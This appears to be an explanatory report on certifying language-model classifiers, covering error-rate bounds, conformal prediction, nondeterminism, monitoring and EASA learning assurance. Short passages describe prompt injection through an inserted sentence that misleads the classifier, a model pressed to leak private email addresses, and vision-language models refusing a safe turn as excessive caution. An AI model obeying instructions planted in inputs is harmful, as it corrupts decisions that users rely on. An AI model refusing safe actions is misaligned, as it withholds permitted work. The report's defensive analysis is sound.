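The paper's numerical example has errors too. It gives 0.830 as a lower bound on safety, but the exact probability from the same figures is 0.826. The formula adds back the cases where two layers fail together but omits the correction for all three failing, so it gives an upper bound. The chain rule should also give the exact probability, but its result is 0.857, so the assumed probabilities can't all be true. These mistakes don't affect the main argument, and Bensalem and colleagues say that their bounds are a target for certification and not "deployable certificates". They also note that the probabilities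 need fresh estimates whenever the model changes.

### When is the worst case tolerable?

If the model chose the most harmful permitted action and arguments for every email, the insurer could tolerate this only if each action did little harm or could be reversed, even at full volume and in any permitted order. Someone would also have to notice the problem in time to reverse it, without relying on the model to report it. It would also have to be safe for emails to wait, because the model could send all of them to the handlers.

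| Action | Worst use of it | Limits that could make this tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| open_file | Opens a file for every email, including advertisements | No payment without a handler; handlers can merge or close files |
| request_document | Repeatedly asks customers for documents the insurer doesn't need | Standard letters only; at most three per claim |
| route_to_human | Sends every email to the handlers | An alarm when the queue grows; enough staff to clear it |
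| close_duplicate | Closes every genuine new claim that the guard lets through | A notice to the customer, with an easy way to reopen the claim |

The first three actions could meet this standard with limits that ordinary code and staffing can provide. The fourth depends on customers reading a notice and replying, which someone in hospital may not do. The insurer could replace this action with flag_duplicate, which puts the email in a handler's queue next to the earlier claim. The pipeline could then never close a genuine claim, so it would meet the bound of 1 in 1,000 however badly the model behaved. A handler who trusted the flag too readily could still close one by mistake.

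If 50 of every 1,000 emails are repeats, the handlers would have at least 50 more emails to read, but the insurer would no longer have to prove that the model rarely confuses new claims with old ones. It would still have to measure whether the model stays within the other bound, of 2 errors in 100 emails, because no guard can check whether the model has chosen correctly between motor and injury.

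## What error rate can be claimed, and for how long?

Each label is either right or wrong, so a claims handler can count errors for each label separately. This is useful because missing an injury claim may be worse than filing a lost luggage claim under "home".

### Bounds from a sample of emails

Suppose the insurer improves its prompt, fixes the configuration and draws a new random sample of 2,000 emails that meet the claim's conditions. A handler finds the wrong label on 60 of them, an error rate of 3.0%. Another sample would give a slightly different count, so the insurer also needs an interval. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from 2.3% to 3.8%. At the lower rate, 60 or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate, 60 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The whole interval is above the 2 errors per 100 emails that the insurer wanted to claim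 as its maximum, even without counting errors in the dates, amounts and actions.

The table breaks down the same invented results by the correct label. The last column gives a one-sided bound because the insurer mainly needs to know how high each rate could be.

| Correct label | Emails | Wrong labels | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| motor | 900 | 18 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| home | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
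| travel | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| injury | 40 | 0 | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| other | 260 | 15 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| all | 2,000 | 60 | 3.0% | 3.7% |

The pipeline missed none of the 40 "injury" emails, but the bound for "injury" is still higher than for every label except "other" because the sample is so small. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. With five labels, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 23%.

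The bound for injury follows from a short calculation. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the probability of seeing none in n emails is (1 - p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)        for n = 40:  p = 0.072

p ≈ 3/n                   for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3
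```

Solving for n gives the number of emails the insurer has to check without finding a single error:

| Bound to support | Error-free emails needed | Handler's time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 25,000 hours |

A single error raises the first requirement from 299 emails to 473. To claim a miss rate below 2% for injury emails alone, the insurer would need 149 of them without a miss. Only 40 in every 2,000 emails report an injury, so a handler would have to read about 7,450 to find that many. It would be quicker to start from old claims that the insurer settled as injuries.

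The insurer also wanted the pipeline to close a genuine new claim as a duplicate in at most 1 of every 1,000 emails. Checking this takes 2,995 emails, but the handler needs to read only the ones that the pipeline closed. If 50 in every 1,000 emails are repeats, the handler reads about 150.

### What testing cannot show

Two papers in 1993 applied this arithmetic to software that lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running one copy of such a system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

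Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only 16 days. An email pipeline is a little like this, because a computer can process years of old mail in a few days. But they add that someone must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. The insurer would need 25,000 hours of reading to support a bound of one in a million.

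In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) modelled an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. After a test without failures, that observer should give the program only a one-half chance of running for the same time again without failing. So after 2,995 error-free emails, the insurer would have roughly an even chance of getting through the next 2,995 without an error. Littlewood and Strigini found that other evidence, such as the developer's record with similar products, can justify only a little more confidence.

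They also warn that fixing a fault can introduce a new one of any size, although most models of software testing assume that a fix makes the program better. The insurer faces the same risk when it rewords its prompt after an error, so it should test the new prompt on emails that did not influence the rewording.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing but also states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The insurer's bounds of 2% and 0.1% are high enough to test. Unauthorised payments must almost never happen, so for those the insurer can rely on its action list instead of testing.

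### Certifying a model on a defined set of prompts

Littlewood and Strigini stress that an error rate measured in testing predicts the rate in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of the real inputs. The insurer can sample its old mail, but a developer who has no real inputs yet has to define the population of inputs to sample from.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for doing this. A tester writes a program that assembles random prompts from a graph of linked elements, such as a car, a barrier and rain. Lumos runs the program a set number of times, has a separate tool judge each answer, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval. Each run starts from the same state, and the judging tool must not remember earlier runs or change between them. Otherwise, the results would not be independent samples from one population.

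In one experiment, two small models that process images and text answered questions about simulated driving scenes. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL-7B gave the correct answer in 83.2% of scenes in clear weather (95% interval 78% to 88%) and 6.0% in heavy rain (3% to 10%). Such a large difference is clear evidence of dependence on the weather. Its meaning is less clear. The correct answer was always yes, so the model's errors were refusals to turn on a clear road, which Chaudhary and colleagues call a critical safety risk in one place and excessive caution in another. (The paper gives the sample size as 200, but 83.2% is not a possible share of 200, so some runs probably used a different number.)

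The intervals apply only to the scenes the program generates, in the proportions the tester chose. An insurer could use Lumos to certify its pipeline on invented emails, but the certificate would not apply to emails from customers who write differently.

### Answering only when confident

Sending an email to a handler when the model's confidence is low can reduce ordinary errors, though it is a poor defence against embedded instructions. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs a system answers and selective risk as its average loss on those inputs, which for labels is the error rate. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with establishing the framework for the trade-off between the two in 2010. According to *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun et al., 2026), operators usually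 set a maximum error rate and look for the threshold that gives the highest coverage within it.

For the insurer's sample, the trade-off might look like this:

| Confidence threshold | Emails answered | Coverage | Wrong labels | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 100% | 60 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 0.80 | 1,700 | 85% | 17 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 1,400 | 70% | 4 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

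With a threshold of 0.80, the label errors fit within the 2% bound, and handlers read 15% of the mail. But the bounds in the table are valid only if the insurer chose the threshold before testing it on these emails. If it tried many thresholds on them and kept the best, it should confirm the result on new emails. The insurer also has to state the denominator in its claim, since the 17 errors are 1.0% of the emails answered but 0.85% of all the emails.

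This method works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators. When each model answered only the half of the items it was most confident about, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 46.4% to 33.2%, which is still too high for most purposes.

For some models, keeping only the most confident answers lowers accuracy. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% on all items to 98.7% on the most confident 30%. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85.3% to 55.1%, and to 11.3% on the most confident 10%. Filtering made almost no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro because its confidence was high on nearly every item. An operator therefore has to check how confidence relates to accuracy for its own model and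 task.

How the software computes confidence can matter as much as the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) compared three methods of computing confidence on medical text, using one 7-billion-parameter model. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 13% for the paper's own method, 40% for another, and 59% for one based on the model's logits. The paper's method also improved the answers, so better ranking by confidence accounts for only part of the difference.

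### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives the handler a short list of labels instead of a single label or none. The operator first collects n calibration emails with known labels. *SAFER* (2025) describes the usual version for classification, which scores each of these emails by how little probability the model gave to the correct label. A cut-off chosen from those scores then determines which labels to list for a new email. Here α is the share of lists that the operator allows to omit the correct label:

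```
score of calibration email i:   s_i = 1 - p(correct label)

cut-off c:                      the k-th smallest score,
                                where k = (n + 1) × (1 - α), rounded up

prediction set:                 every label with 1 - p(label) ≤ c

guarantee:                      P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 - α
```

Suppose the insurer has 19 calibration emails and accepts α = 0.10. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.65, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.35. Three emails from earlier examples would get these sets:

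| Email | Most probable labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Parked car | motor 0.70, other 0.12 | motor |
| New address | home 0.50, other 0.40 | home, other |
| Neck pain, motor listed first | motor 0.47, injury 0.38 | motor, injury |
| Neck pain, injury listed first | injury 0.51, motor 0.34 | injury |

The pipeline can process the parked-car email and send the new-address email to a handler, who will see that "home" is wrong. A set can also be empty, which *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets as a sign that the input is too unusual for any of the classes. In the last two rows, the set changes with the order of the labels in the prompt, so the insurer has to recalibrate if it reorders them.

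The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration emails and the new one is equally likely. The new email's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. For 18 of the 20 ranks, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the correct label. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the result holds for any scoring function and any distribution of data, as long as the cases are exchangeable. A bad model still meets the guarantee, but its sets contain too many labels to be of much use.

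However, 90% is an average over all emails. Injury emails are only 2% of the insurer's mail, so their sets could all omit the injury label and the overall figure could still exceed 90%. The insurer can calibrate on injury emails separately, but the formula needs at least 49 of them to give a usable cut-off for a 98% guarantee, and the sample has 40.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 19 calibration emails, there is about a 1 in 12 chance that the cut-off gives coverage below 80%. Several hundred emails would make a shortfall that large very unlikely.

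The guarantee also doesn't limit errors among the sets with a single label, which are the ones the insurer would process automatically. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 sets contain two labels and always include the right one, while the other 600 contain one label each and 100 of those are wrong. Coverage is 90%, but one in six of the automatic labels is wrong. The insurer has to measure that rate directly, as it would for a confidence threshold.

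### When the mail changes

Both the error bounds and the conformal guarantee assume that future emails resemble the sample. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five conventional models predicted kidney disease with prediction sets that should have been right for 90% of patients. On a different group of patients, coverage was below 30% for all five. *Green SARC* (2026) found the opposite error when predicting the cost of running AI agents. A cut-off calibrated on short conversations gave 98.8% coverage on long ones, above the 90% target, which meant rejecting work unnecessarily. Continuously adjusting the cut-off restored coverage to 90.0%, but this requires finding out the true value soon after each prediction, so an insurer would have to keep paying handlers to label emails.

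The insurer can adjust the overall error rate for a change in the mix of emails without labelling any more of them. If "other" emails grew from 13% to 39% of the total and nothing else changed, the error rates in the first table would give an overall rate of 3.8% instead of 3.0%. But if a new kind of damage appears, or customers begin to write their claims with a chatbot, the error rates for each label may change, and the insurer would have to label new emails to measure by how much.

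Errors can also repeat across similar emails. Suppose the sample of 2,000 is 200 standard broker letters, each sent ten times with a different name and date. If the model always treats the ten copies alike, the sample is evidence about only 200 cases. With no errors, the upper bound would be 1.5%, not 0.15%. The insurer should look for near-copies before computing a bound, and count each group once if it wants to know about new letters. Running the same email five times doesn't create five independent cases either.

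### When the reference labels are wrong

The handler makes mistakes too. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 reference labels (1%) are wrong. If the model was right on all 20, the handler counted 20 correct answers as errors, and the true count is 40 instead of 60. If the model made the same 20 mistakes as the handler, the true count is 80. The error rate within this sample alone could then be anywhere from 2% to 4%, which is too uncertain to support a claim of 0.1%.

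Published benchmarks have the same problem. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, report that every public benchmark they examined for extracting structured data was full of wrong or inconsistent reference answers. They work for Cleanlab, which sells software for finding such errors. Their claim is plausible, but they give only examples and no overall error rate.

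They also built a benchmark of insurance claims with more carefully checked answers. The best of five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 77.5% of the fields right, but it got every field right in only 40% of the documents. GPT-5 did so in 30%. All the document scores are multiples of one thirtieth, so the benchmark may contain only 30 documents. If so, the exact 95% interval for Gemini's 40% runs from 23% to 59%, and the ranking of the models is very uncertain.

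The insurer can have a second handler check the emails where the model and the first handler disagree. If only those are checked, the measured error rate can only fall. To find mistakes that the model shares with the first handler, the second handler also has to check a random sample of the emails where they agree, without seeing either label.

### Different outputs from identical requests

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token, but the output can still vary between runs. Horace He and others explained the main cause in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how a provider's server processes several customers' requests together in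 a batch, whose size can change the order of the additions. If two labels are almost tied, a tiny difference may be enough to change the result. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the difference doesn't come from random sampling.

Willison (2025), a software blogger, reports that the company released code to remove the dependence on batch size and demonstrated it with Qwen3-8B. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's article, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs without such code, and says full determinism adds about 34% overhead. A single label has far fewer chances to diverge than a long text. Still, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites studies in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at zero temperature.

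An error rate is still valid despite this variation if the insurer tests the pipeline under the same conditions as in live use. A test at night on a quiet server might not match those conditions. Because of the variation, the insurer can't reconstruct a past decision by running the email again, so it has to store the original output.

Different decoding settings can change the result much more. Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether Qwen3 4B would reveal private email addresses when prompts pressed it to. From one answer per prompt at the default settings, they put the probability of a safe answer between 94% and 99%. When they used a tool that accounts for all the answers the model could generate, the bounds on that probability averaged 52% to 76%.

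### When the model changes

An insurer that rents its model does not control the whole configuration. The provider may retire a version, forcing the insurer to switch, or change what runs under the same model name. Even if the model stays the same, different graphics chips, drivers or software libraries can alter the numerical results. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that OpenAI warns that responses to identical requests may differ slightly over time, and supplies a system fingerprint to help customers track changes.

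After an announced replacement, the insurer can run the new version on its 2,000 marked emails. This takes none of the handlers' time because the emails already have correct labels. The insurer should also mark some recent emails, because the old ones may no longer be representative and the developers may have adjusted the prompt to suit them.

A silent replacement is harder to notice. Suppose handlers mark 100 random emails a week, and the insurer investigates if they find at least 20 errors in four weeks. At the usual error rate of 3%, they would expect 12 errors, and a false alarm would occur in about 2% of four-week periods. If the rate doubled to 6%, they would expect 24, and would find at least 20 about four times in five. Over those four weeks, an insurer that receives 1,000 emails a day would have mislabelled about 840 more emails than usual.

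The insurer can detect many model changes sooner by running the same few hundred emails every day and comparing the labels with the previous day's. If about 1% of labels normally change and one morning 6% do, the configuration has probably changed. This daily run can't detect a change in the incoming mail, so the insurer still needs the weekly sample.

### What to fix and what to log

An error rate applies until the configuration, the mail or the meaning of the labels changes, not for a fixed period. The insurer therefore has to keep constant what it can and record enough to notice when something else has changed.

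| Part of the claim | Keep fixed | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The rules for which emails count | The result of each check, and the share of mail that goes to handlers |
| Configuration | Model version, prompt, label order, schema, decoding settings, confidence threshold and surrounding code | The version of each part, and the provider's fingerprint if there is one |
| Correct labels | The written definition of each label | Every handler's label, including disagreements |
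| Sample | The method of drawing emails and grouping near-copies | The dates, the number of emails for each label, and every error |
| Results | The action for each label or prediction set | The exact input, the original output, the label probabilities and any later correction |

If the insurer changes anything in the configuration row, it needs a new measurement before it can repeat the claim, although medical-device regulators sometimes approve a plan for such changes in advance. If it can't pin the model version, it should at least date the claim, as in "Of 2,000 emails received between January and March 2026, this configuration mislabelled 60." That sentence will stay true, but the insurer needs the weekly sample to judge whether the rate still predicts next month's errors.

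## Could a language-model classifier be certified like other machine-learning components?

The insurer can decide for itself whether a measured error rate is good enough, but an aircraft manufacturer must first get an aviation authority to approve its equipment. The authority examines how the manufacturer developed the equipment as well as how it performs, and a company that builds on someone else's language model knows little about how that model was made.

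Aviation has work very like the insurer's. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report safety occurrences in their own words, and experts sort the reports. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) lists this sorting among the early uses of language models in the industry. Suppose an authority has a language model assign each report one of five labels: bird_strike, runway_incursion (someone or something on a runway without permission), technical_failure, medical or other. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) names similar uses, such as automatic risk classification, in its guidance on machine learning. But it covers its three safety-management examples in a single page, compared with 14 for a camera-based landing system developed with the company Daedalean. That system is a narrow model with stated limits, intended for hard-surface runways in daytime visual conditions, according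 to AINonline (2024).

### EASA's learning assurance

Engineers who write conventional aircraft software trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. They can't do this with a neural network, because no particular line of code recognises a runway. EASA's alternative, learning assurance, relies on evidence about the data, the training and how well the trained model works on new cases. EASA set it out in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. A concept paper gives companies early notice of what the agency may require, and isn't binding.

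The process starts with the intended use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes three definitions as central: the concept of operations, which explains how people will use the system; the operational domain of the whole system; and the operational design domain (ODD) of the part that contains the model. In the example, the operational domain might include every report that arrives through the authority's website, and the ODD only English reports of up to 1,000 words about a single occurrence.

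The ODD is also one of two domains that EASA uses as a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the agency's latest draft. Engineers can't trace a particular output to a requirement, so they show instead that it occurred within conditions the system was designed to handle.

The next step is data management, where EASA wants the training and test data to be correct, complete and representative. If helicopter crews write 5% of the authority's reports, the data should include enough of their reports. Someone also has to check the labels, since a model trained on wrong labels will learn to repeat the errors.

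The developer then trains the model and verifies it. EASA mentions the trade-off between bias and variance, which in machine learning are two sources of error. A model with high bias is too simple to capture the pattern, while one with high variance changes a lot when the training sample changes. High variance often shows up as a large generalisation gap:

```
generalisation gap = error rate on new reports - error rate on training reports
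```

A classifier that mislabels 1% of its training reports and 4% of new ones has a generalisation gap of 3 percentage points. A large gap suggests that the classifier has memorised details of its training data.

EASA also wants models to be robust and free of unintended behaviour. It sponsored a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, on practical methods for testing generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of both the learning algorithm and the model. A developer can test the algorithm's robustness by retraining on slightly different data and checking whether the resulting model is similar, and the model's robustness by slightly altering an input and checking whether the output stays the same.

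In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds configuration control and monitoring in service. An authority should ask how the operator will detect falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. The evidence needed depends on what a failure could cause, so a classifier that helps an analyst find old reports needs much less than one that steers an aircraft.

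### Are language models in scope?

EASA's long-term roadmap includes language models, but Issue 02 of its guidance does not yet apply to them, which is why accounts disagree about whether the agency's work covers them. Issue 02 classes generative AI that uses large language models as hybrid AI, its term for combinations of different approaches, such as machine learning and reasoning from explicit rules. Hybrid AI is on the roadmap, but Issue 02 limits its own guidance "for now" to machine learning and deep learning.

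The first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, followed in November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. Hybrid and generative systems are to come later, which matches the order in Issue 02.

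EASA (2026) then released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. The announcement lists reinforcement learning and symbolic AI as additions but doesn't mention language models. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft explicitly includes them and allows off-the-shelf models under strict limits on how critical their function is. That is one blogger's reading of the opening chapters, and the final version may differ, but it fits the agency's earlier plans. In a set of EASA slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller gave language models as an example of hybrid AI and listed Issue 03 as the next step.

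The category matters to anyone seeking approval for a fixed-label classifier. A language model is a deep neural network and contains no explicit reasoning rules. If its developer trains it further on labelled reports and the software reads only its scores for five labels, the result looks much like supervised learning. An applicant could argue that the existing guidance covers it. It is unclear whether EASA would agree, because Issue 02 sorts models by technique and not by how many outputs they may produce.

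EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would bring the general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* repeats this plan, but EASA's September paper lists only the first proposal among its recent work.

The industry's own standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its main standard, to be issued as both ARP6983 and ED-324, will cover how manufacturers should develop and assure aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE listed a target of 31 December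 2026. Neither organisation appears to have published the standard by early October 2026.

There appears to be no public example of an aviation authority certifying a language-model classifier. *AviationLMM* (2026), a proposal for a large model trained on many kinds of aviation data, leaves certification-grade evidence to future research. Ryan reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the finalists for an award at EASA's September 2026 conference included an AI system for analysing safety reports. This suggests that the industry wants such tools, though an award would not certify the system.

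### Testing the classifier against each objective

Without a precedent, we can only ask what evidence an applicant could produce. The authority in the example has three options. It could train a small classifier from scratch on its own labelled reports. It could download an open-weights language model (one whose developer has published its parameters) and fine-tune it on the same reports. Or it could rent a model from a provider and describe the labels in a prompt.

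The table compares them on the main objectives of learning assurance. "Yes" means that the authority could produce the evidence, whether or not it would be favourable.

| Objective | Small classifier trained from scratch | Open-weight language model, fine-tuned | Rented language model, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the function and the ODD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Show that the test data are correct and representative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
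| Show that the training data are correct, complete and representative | Yes | Fine-tuning data only | No |
| Document and verify the training | Yes | Fine-tuning only | No |
| Show that the model generalises to new reports | Yes | Yes, if the reports were not in the pretraining data | Yes, under the same condition |
| Show that retraining on slightly different data gives a similar model | Yes | Fine-tuning only | No |
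| Show that small changes to a report rarely change its label | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the version tested |
| Show the absence of unintended behaviour | Partly | Partly, with more to test | Partly, with more to test |
| Control the configuration | Yes | Yes | Only as far as the provider allows |
| Monitor the classifier in service | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A language model is in the same position as a narrow model on the first two objectives and the last. Its errors can be counted because the label set is closed, and its operational design domain (ODD) is no harder to define than that of a small classifier that reads the same reports.

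Generalisation requires more care. The test reports must not appear in the model's training data. The authority can ensure this for a small classifier by setting some reports aside, but a language model may already have been trained on published safety reports. Some databases publish an expert's classification with each report, so the training data could include the answers too. The authority should therefore test with unpublished reports, preferably ones written after the model's release. A prompted model also has no task-specific training data, so the authority can't compute a generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error rates on training data and new data. It can still measure the error rate on new reports, which is more important.

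The authority can also test, without knowing how the model was made, whether its output is stable under small changes to the input. But a prompted language model is sensitive to its instructions and the order of its labels as well. A conventional classifier is given no instructions or list of labels, because its five outputs are part of the network. Fine-tuning a language model reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it, as with Zhang and colleagues' decision models.

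Unintended behaviour is harder to test for in a language model because the model has many abilities that the task doesn't use, such as following instructions inside a report. Someone who wanted to hide a mistake could add a sentence claiming that the safety office had already classified the event as medical. A small classifier can also be misled, for instance by a report full of words that usually describe birds, but it never learned to follow instructions, so there is one less kind of attack to test for.

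Open weights give the authority control over the configuration. It can store the exact parameters, run them on its own computers and repeat an old test years later. With a rented model, it would have no copy to examine after an incident, even if a contract required the provider to keep the version unchanged.

Both language models fall short on the objectives for training data and the training process. The authority can fully document the fine-tuning, from the labelled reports to the settings of each training run. It can also repeat the fine-tuning with a slightly different sample to see how much the model changes. Neither step covers the pretraining, which someone else carried out on data that the authority usually can't inspect.

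### Would publishing the pretraining data help?

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes a detailed scheme for grading these summaries on completeness, correctness, consistency and clarity. One item is whether a provider that used other sources of data has described them. The authority could learn from a good summary what kinds of material a developer collected, but not how many of the texts describe runway incursions or whether those descriptions are accurate.

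Even full publication of the pretraining set wouldn't satisfy the objective as EASA wrote it, because learning assurance requires data to be representative of the ODD. The authority's labelled reports can be representative of the pilots' safety reports it expects to receive. But a pretraining set consists almost entirely of text from outside the ODD, such as recipes, novels and computer code, which the developer includes on purpose.

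Nobody could check a pretraining set for correctness either. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each report can check the labels of 10,000 reports in about 83 hours. But a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 57,000 years to read a pretraining set of 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 7.5 trillion words. Software can search the data for duplicates or particular topics, but it can't confirm that all of it is true.

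EASA would therefore need a different objective for pretrained models, since better documentation from their developers would not be enough. It could treat the pretrained model as a starting point with unknown properties and ask for more evidence about the finished classifier. If the blog post describes Proposed Issue 03 accurately, the allowance for off-the-shelf models does something like this, because it relies on careful evaluation of performance and limits how critical the function can be.

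### The case for a small classifier

The small classifier could meet nearly every objective, so the authority should first find out whether it is accurate enough. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) offers some evidence from a similar task, labelling sponsored segments in YouTube videos on channels for children using a fixed list of categories from European consumer law. The team compared methods that train a model on labelled examples with methods that don't, including an automatic search for better prompts. Every trained method scored higher than every untrained one on each part of the task.

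This favours training over prompting, but it does not show that small models beat large ones, since a large model can also be trained. The comparison uses the best configuration of each method, which could favour a method with many configurations to choose from. The result comes from one set of advertisements and may not carry over to safety reports. Still, on those advertisements, a written definition of each label was clearly no substitute for examples, even though the team copied the official definitions into the prompt word for word.

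Pretraining provides knowledge that a few thousand examples can't. Suppose the authority's training reports all mention "birds", and a pilot then writes that the aircraft flew through a flock of geese. A classifier trained only on those reports has no information about geese, but a language model can connect geese with birds because its pretraining text mentions geese many times. The authority values the model for this knowledge but can't document where it came from.

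Many small text classifiers are a compromise between these options. Their developers take a pretrained encoder, a small network that converts text into numbers, and train it on the task. The encoder will probably recognise geese as birds, and the authority can store and run it cheaply. But like a language model, the encoder was pretrained on a large body of text. If the authority rejects language models because their pretraining is undocumented, it must also reject most of these classifiers, unless it accepts a smaller gap in the evidence but not a larger one.

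### AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and the AI Act

The same gap arises in other frameworks, such as AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. The argument covers the component's safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model can make most of this argument for the fine-tuning, but has to acknowledge that the earlier training is largely unexamined.

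AMLAS was also written before vehicles took instructions in ordinary language. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) studied cars driven by a model that combines camera images, text and driving actions. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. Yu and colleagues found that existing methods, including ones that build on AMLAS, don't address this kind of hazard, so they added separate arguments for rejecting dangerous instructions and for carrying out safe ones. The report classifier needs only the first kind of argument, because it should never carry out an instruction in a report.

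ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. The consultancy exida (2025) lists its main clauses, including those on data, verification, safety analysis, measures during operation, and confidence in the software tools used for development. None of the listed clauses is specifically about pretrained models. The clause on data would raise the same questions as EASA's objectives. The clause on tools may better fit a model from another company, though a tool that helps build a vehicle is different from a component that operates inside it.

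The AI Act imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including requirements for the quality of training data. After an amendment in July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. In aviation, the Act applies through EASA's rules, which is why the agency wrote its 2025 proposal. The insurer's pipeline would probably not be high-risk, because the Act's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, not sorting claims.

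Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their training data and examine it for bias. Standard Intelligence, in a guide for companies that build on general-purpose models, concludes that these companies can't meet this requirement for the pretraining data because they can't inspect it. The guide recommends keeping a register of what the model's developer has disclosed and reviewing it with each new version. The register would show that a company made a reasonable effort, but it wouldn't supply the information the developer hasn't disclosed. The guide is a commercial interpretation, and courts or regulators may decide that the duty covers only the data a company uses itself.

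### Behaviour or development?

These difficulties would matter less if certifiers judged a classifier only by what it does in its ODD. There is a good case for doing so, because a mislabelled runway incursion is equally dangerous whether or not the classifier has complete records. Suppose the small classifier mislabels 5% of new reports and the fine-tuned language model 2%. An authority that rejected the language model because of its pretraining would have better records but 300 more errors in every 10,000 reports.

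Some of EASA's ideas support judging a system by its behaviour. The agency accepts that nobody can check every response of a learning system, and aims to keep uncertainty within known limits instead of requiring complete proof. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 would also give credit for experience from "shadow operations", in which a system processes real data without affecting anything. The authority could run its classifier this way for a year while analysts continue to sort the reports themselves, and then compare the labels. If a system demonstrably makes operations safer, the draft would also allow its assurance level to drop by one step, within firm limits.

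But EASA doesn't accept behaviour alone as sufficient. Its September paper states that a machine-learning model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Other certifiers take a similar approach. The assessment in Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) covers data collection and preparation, model design and model evaluation.

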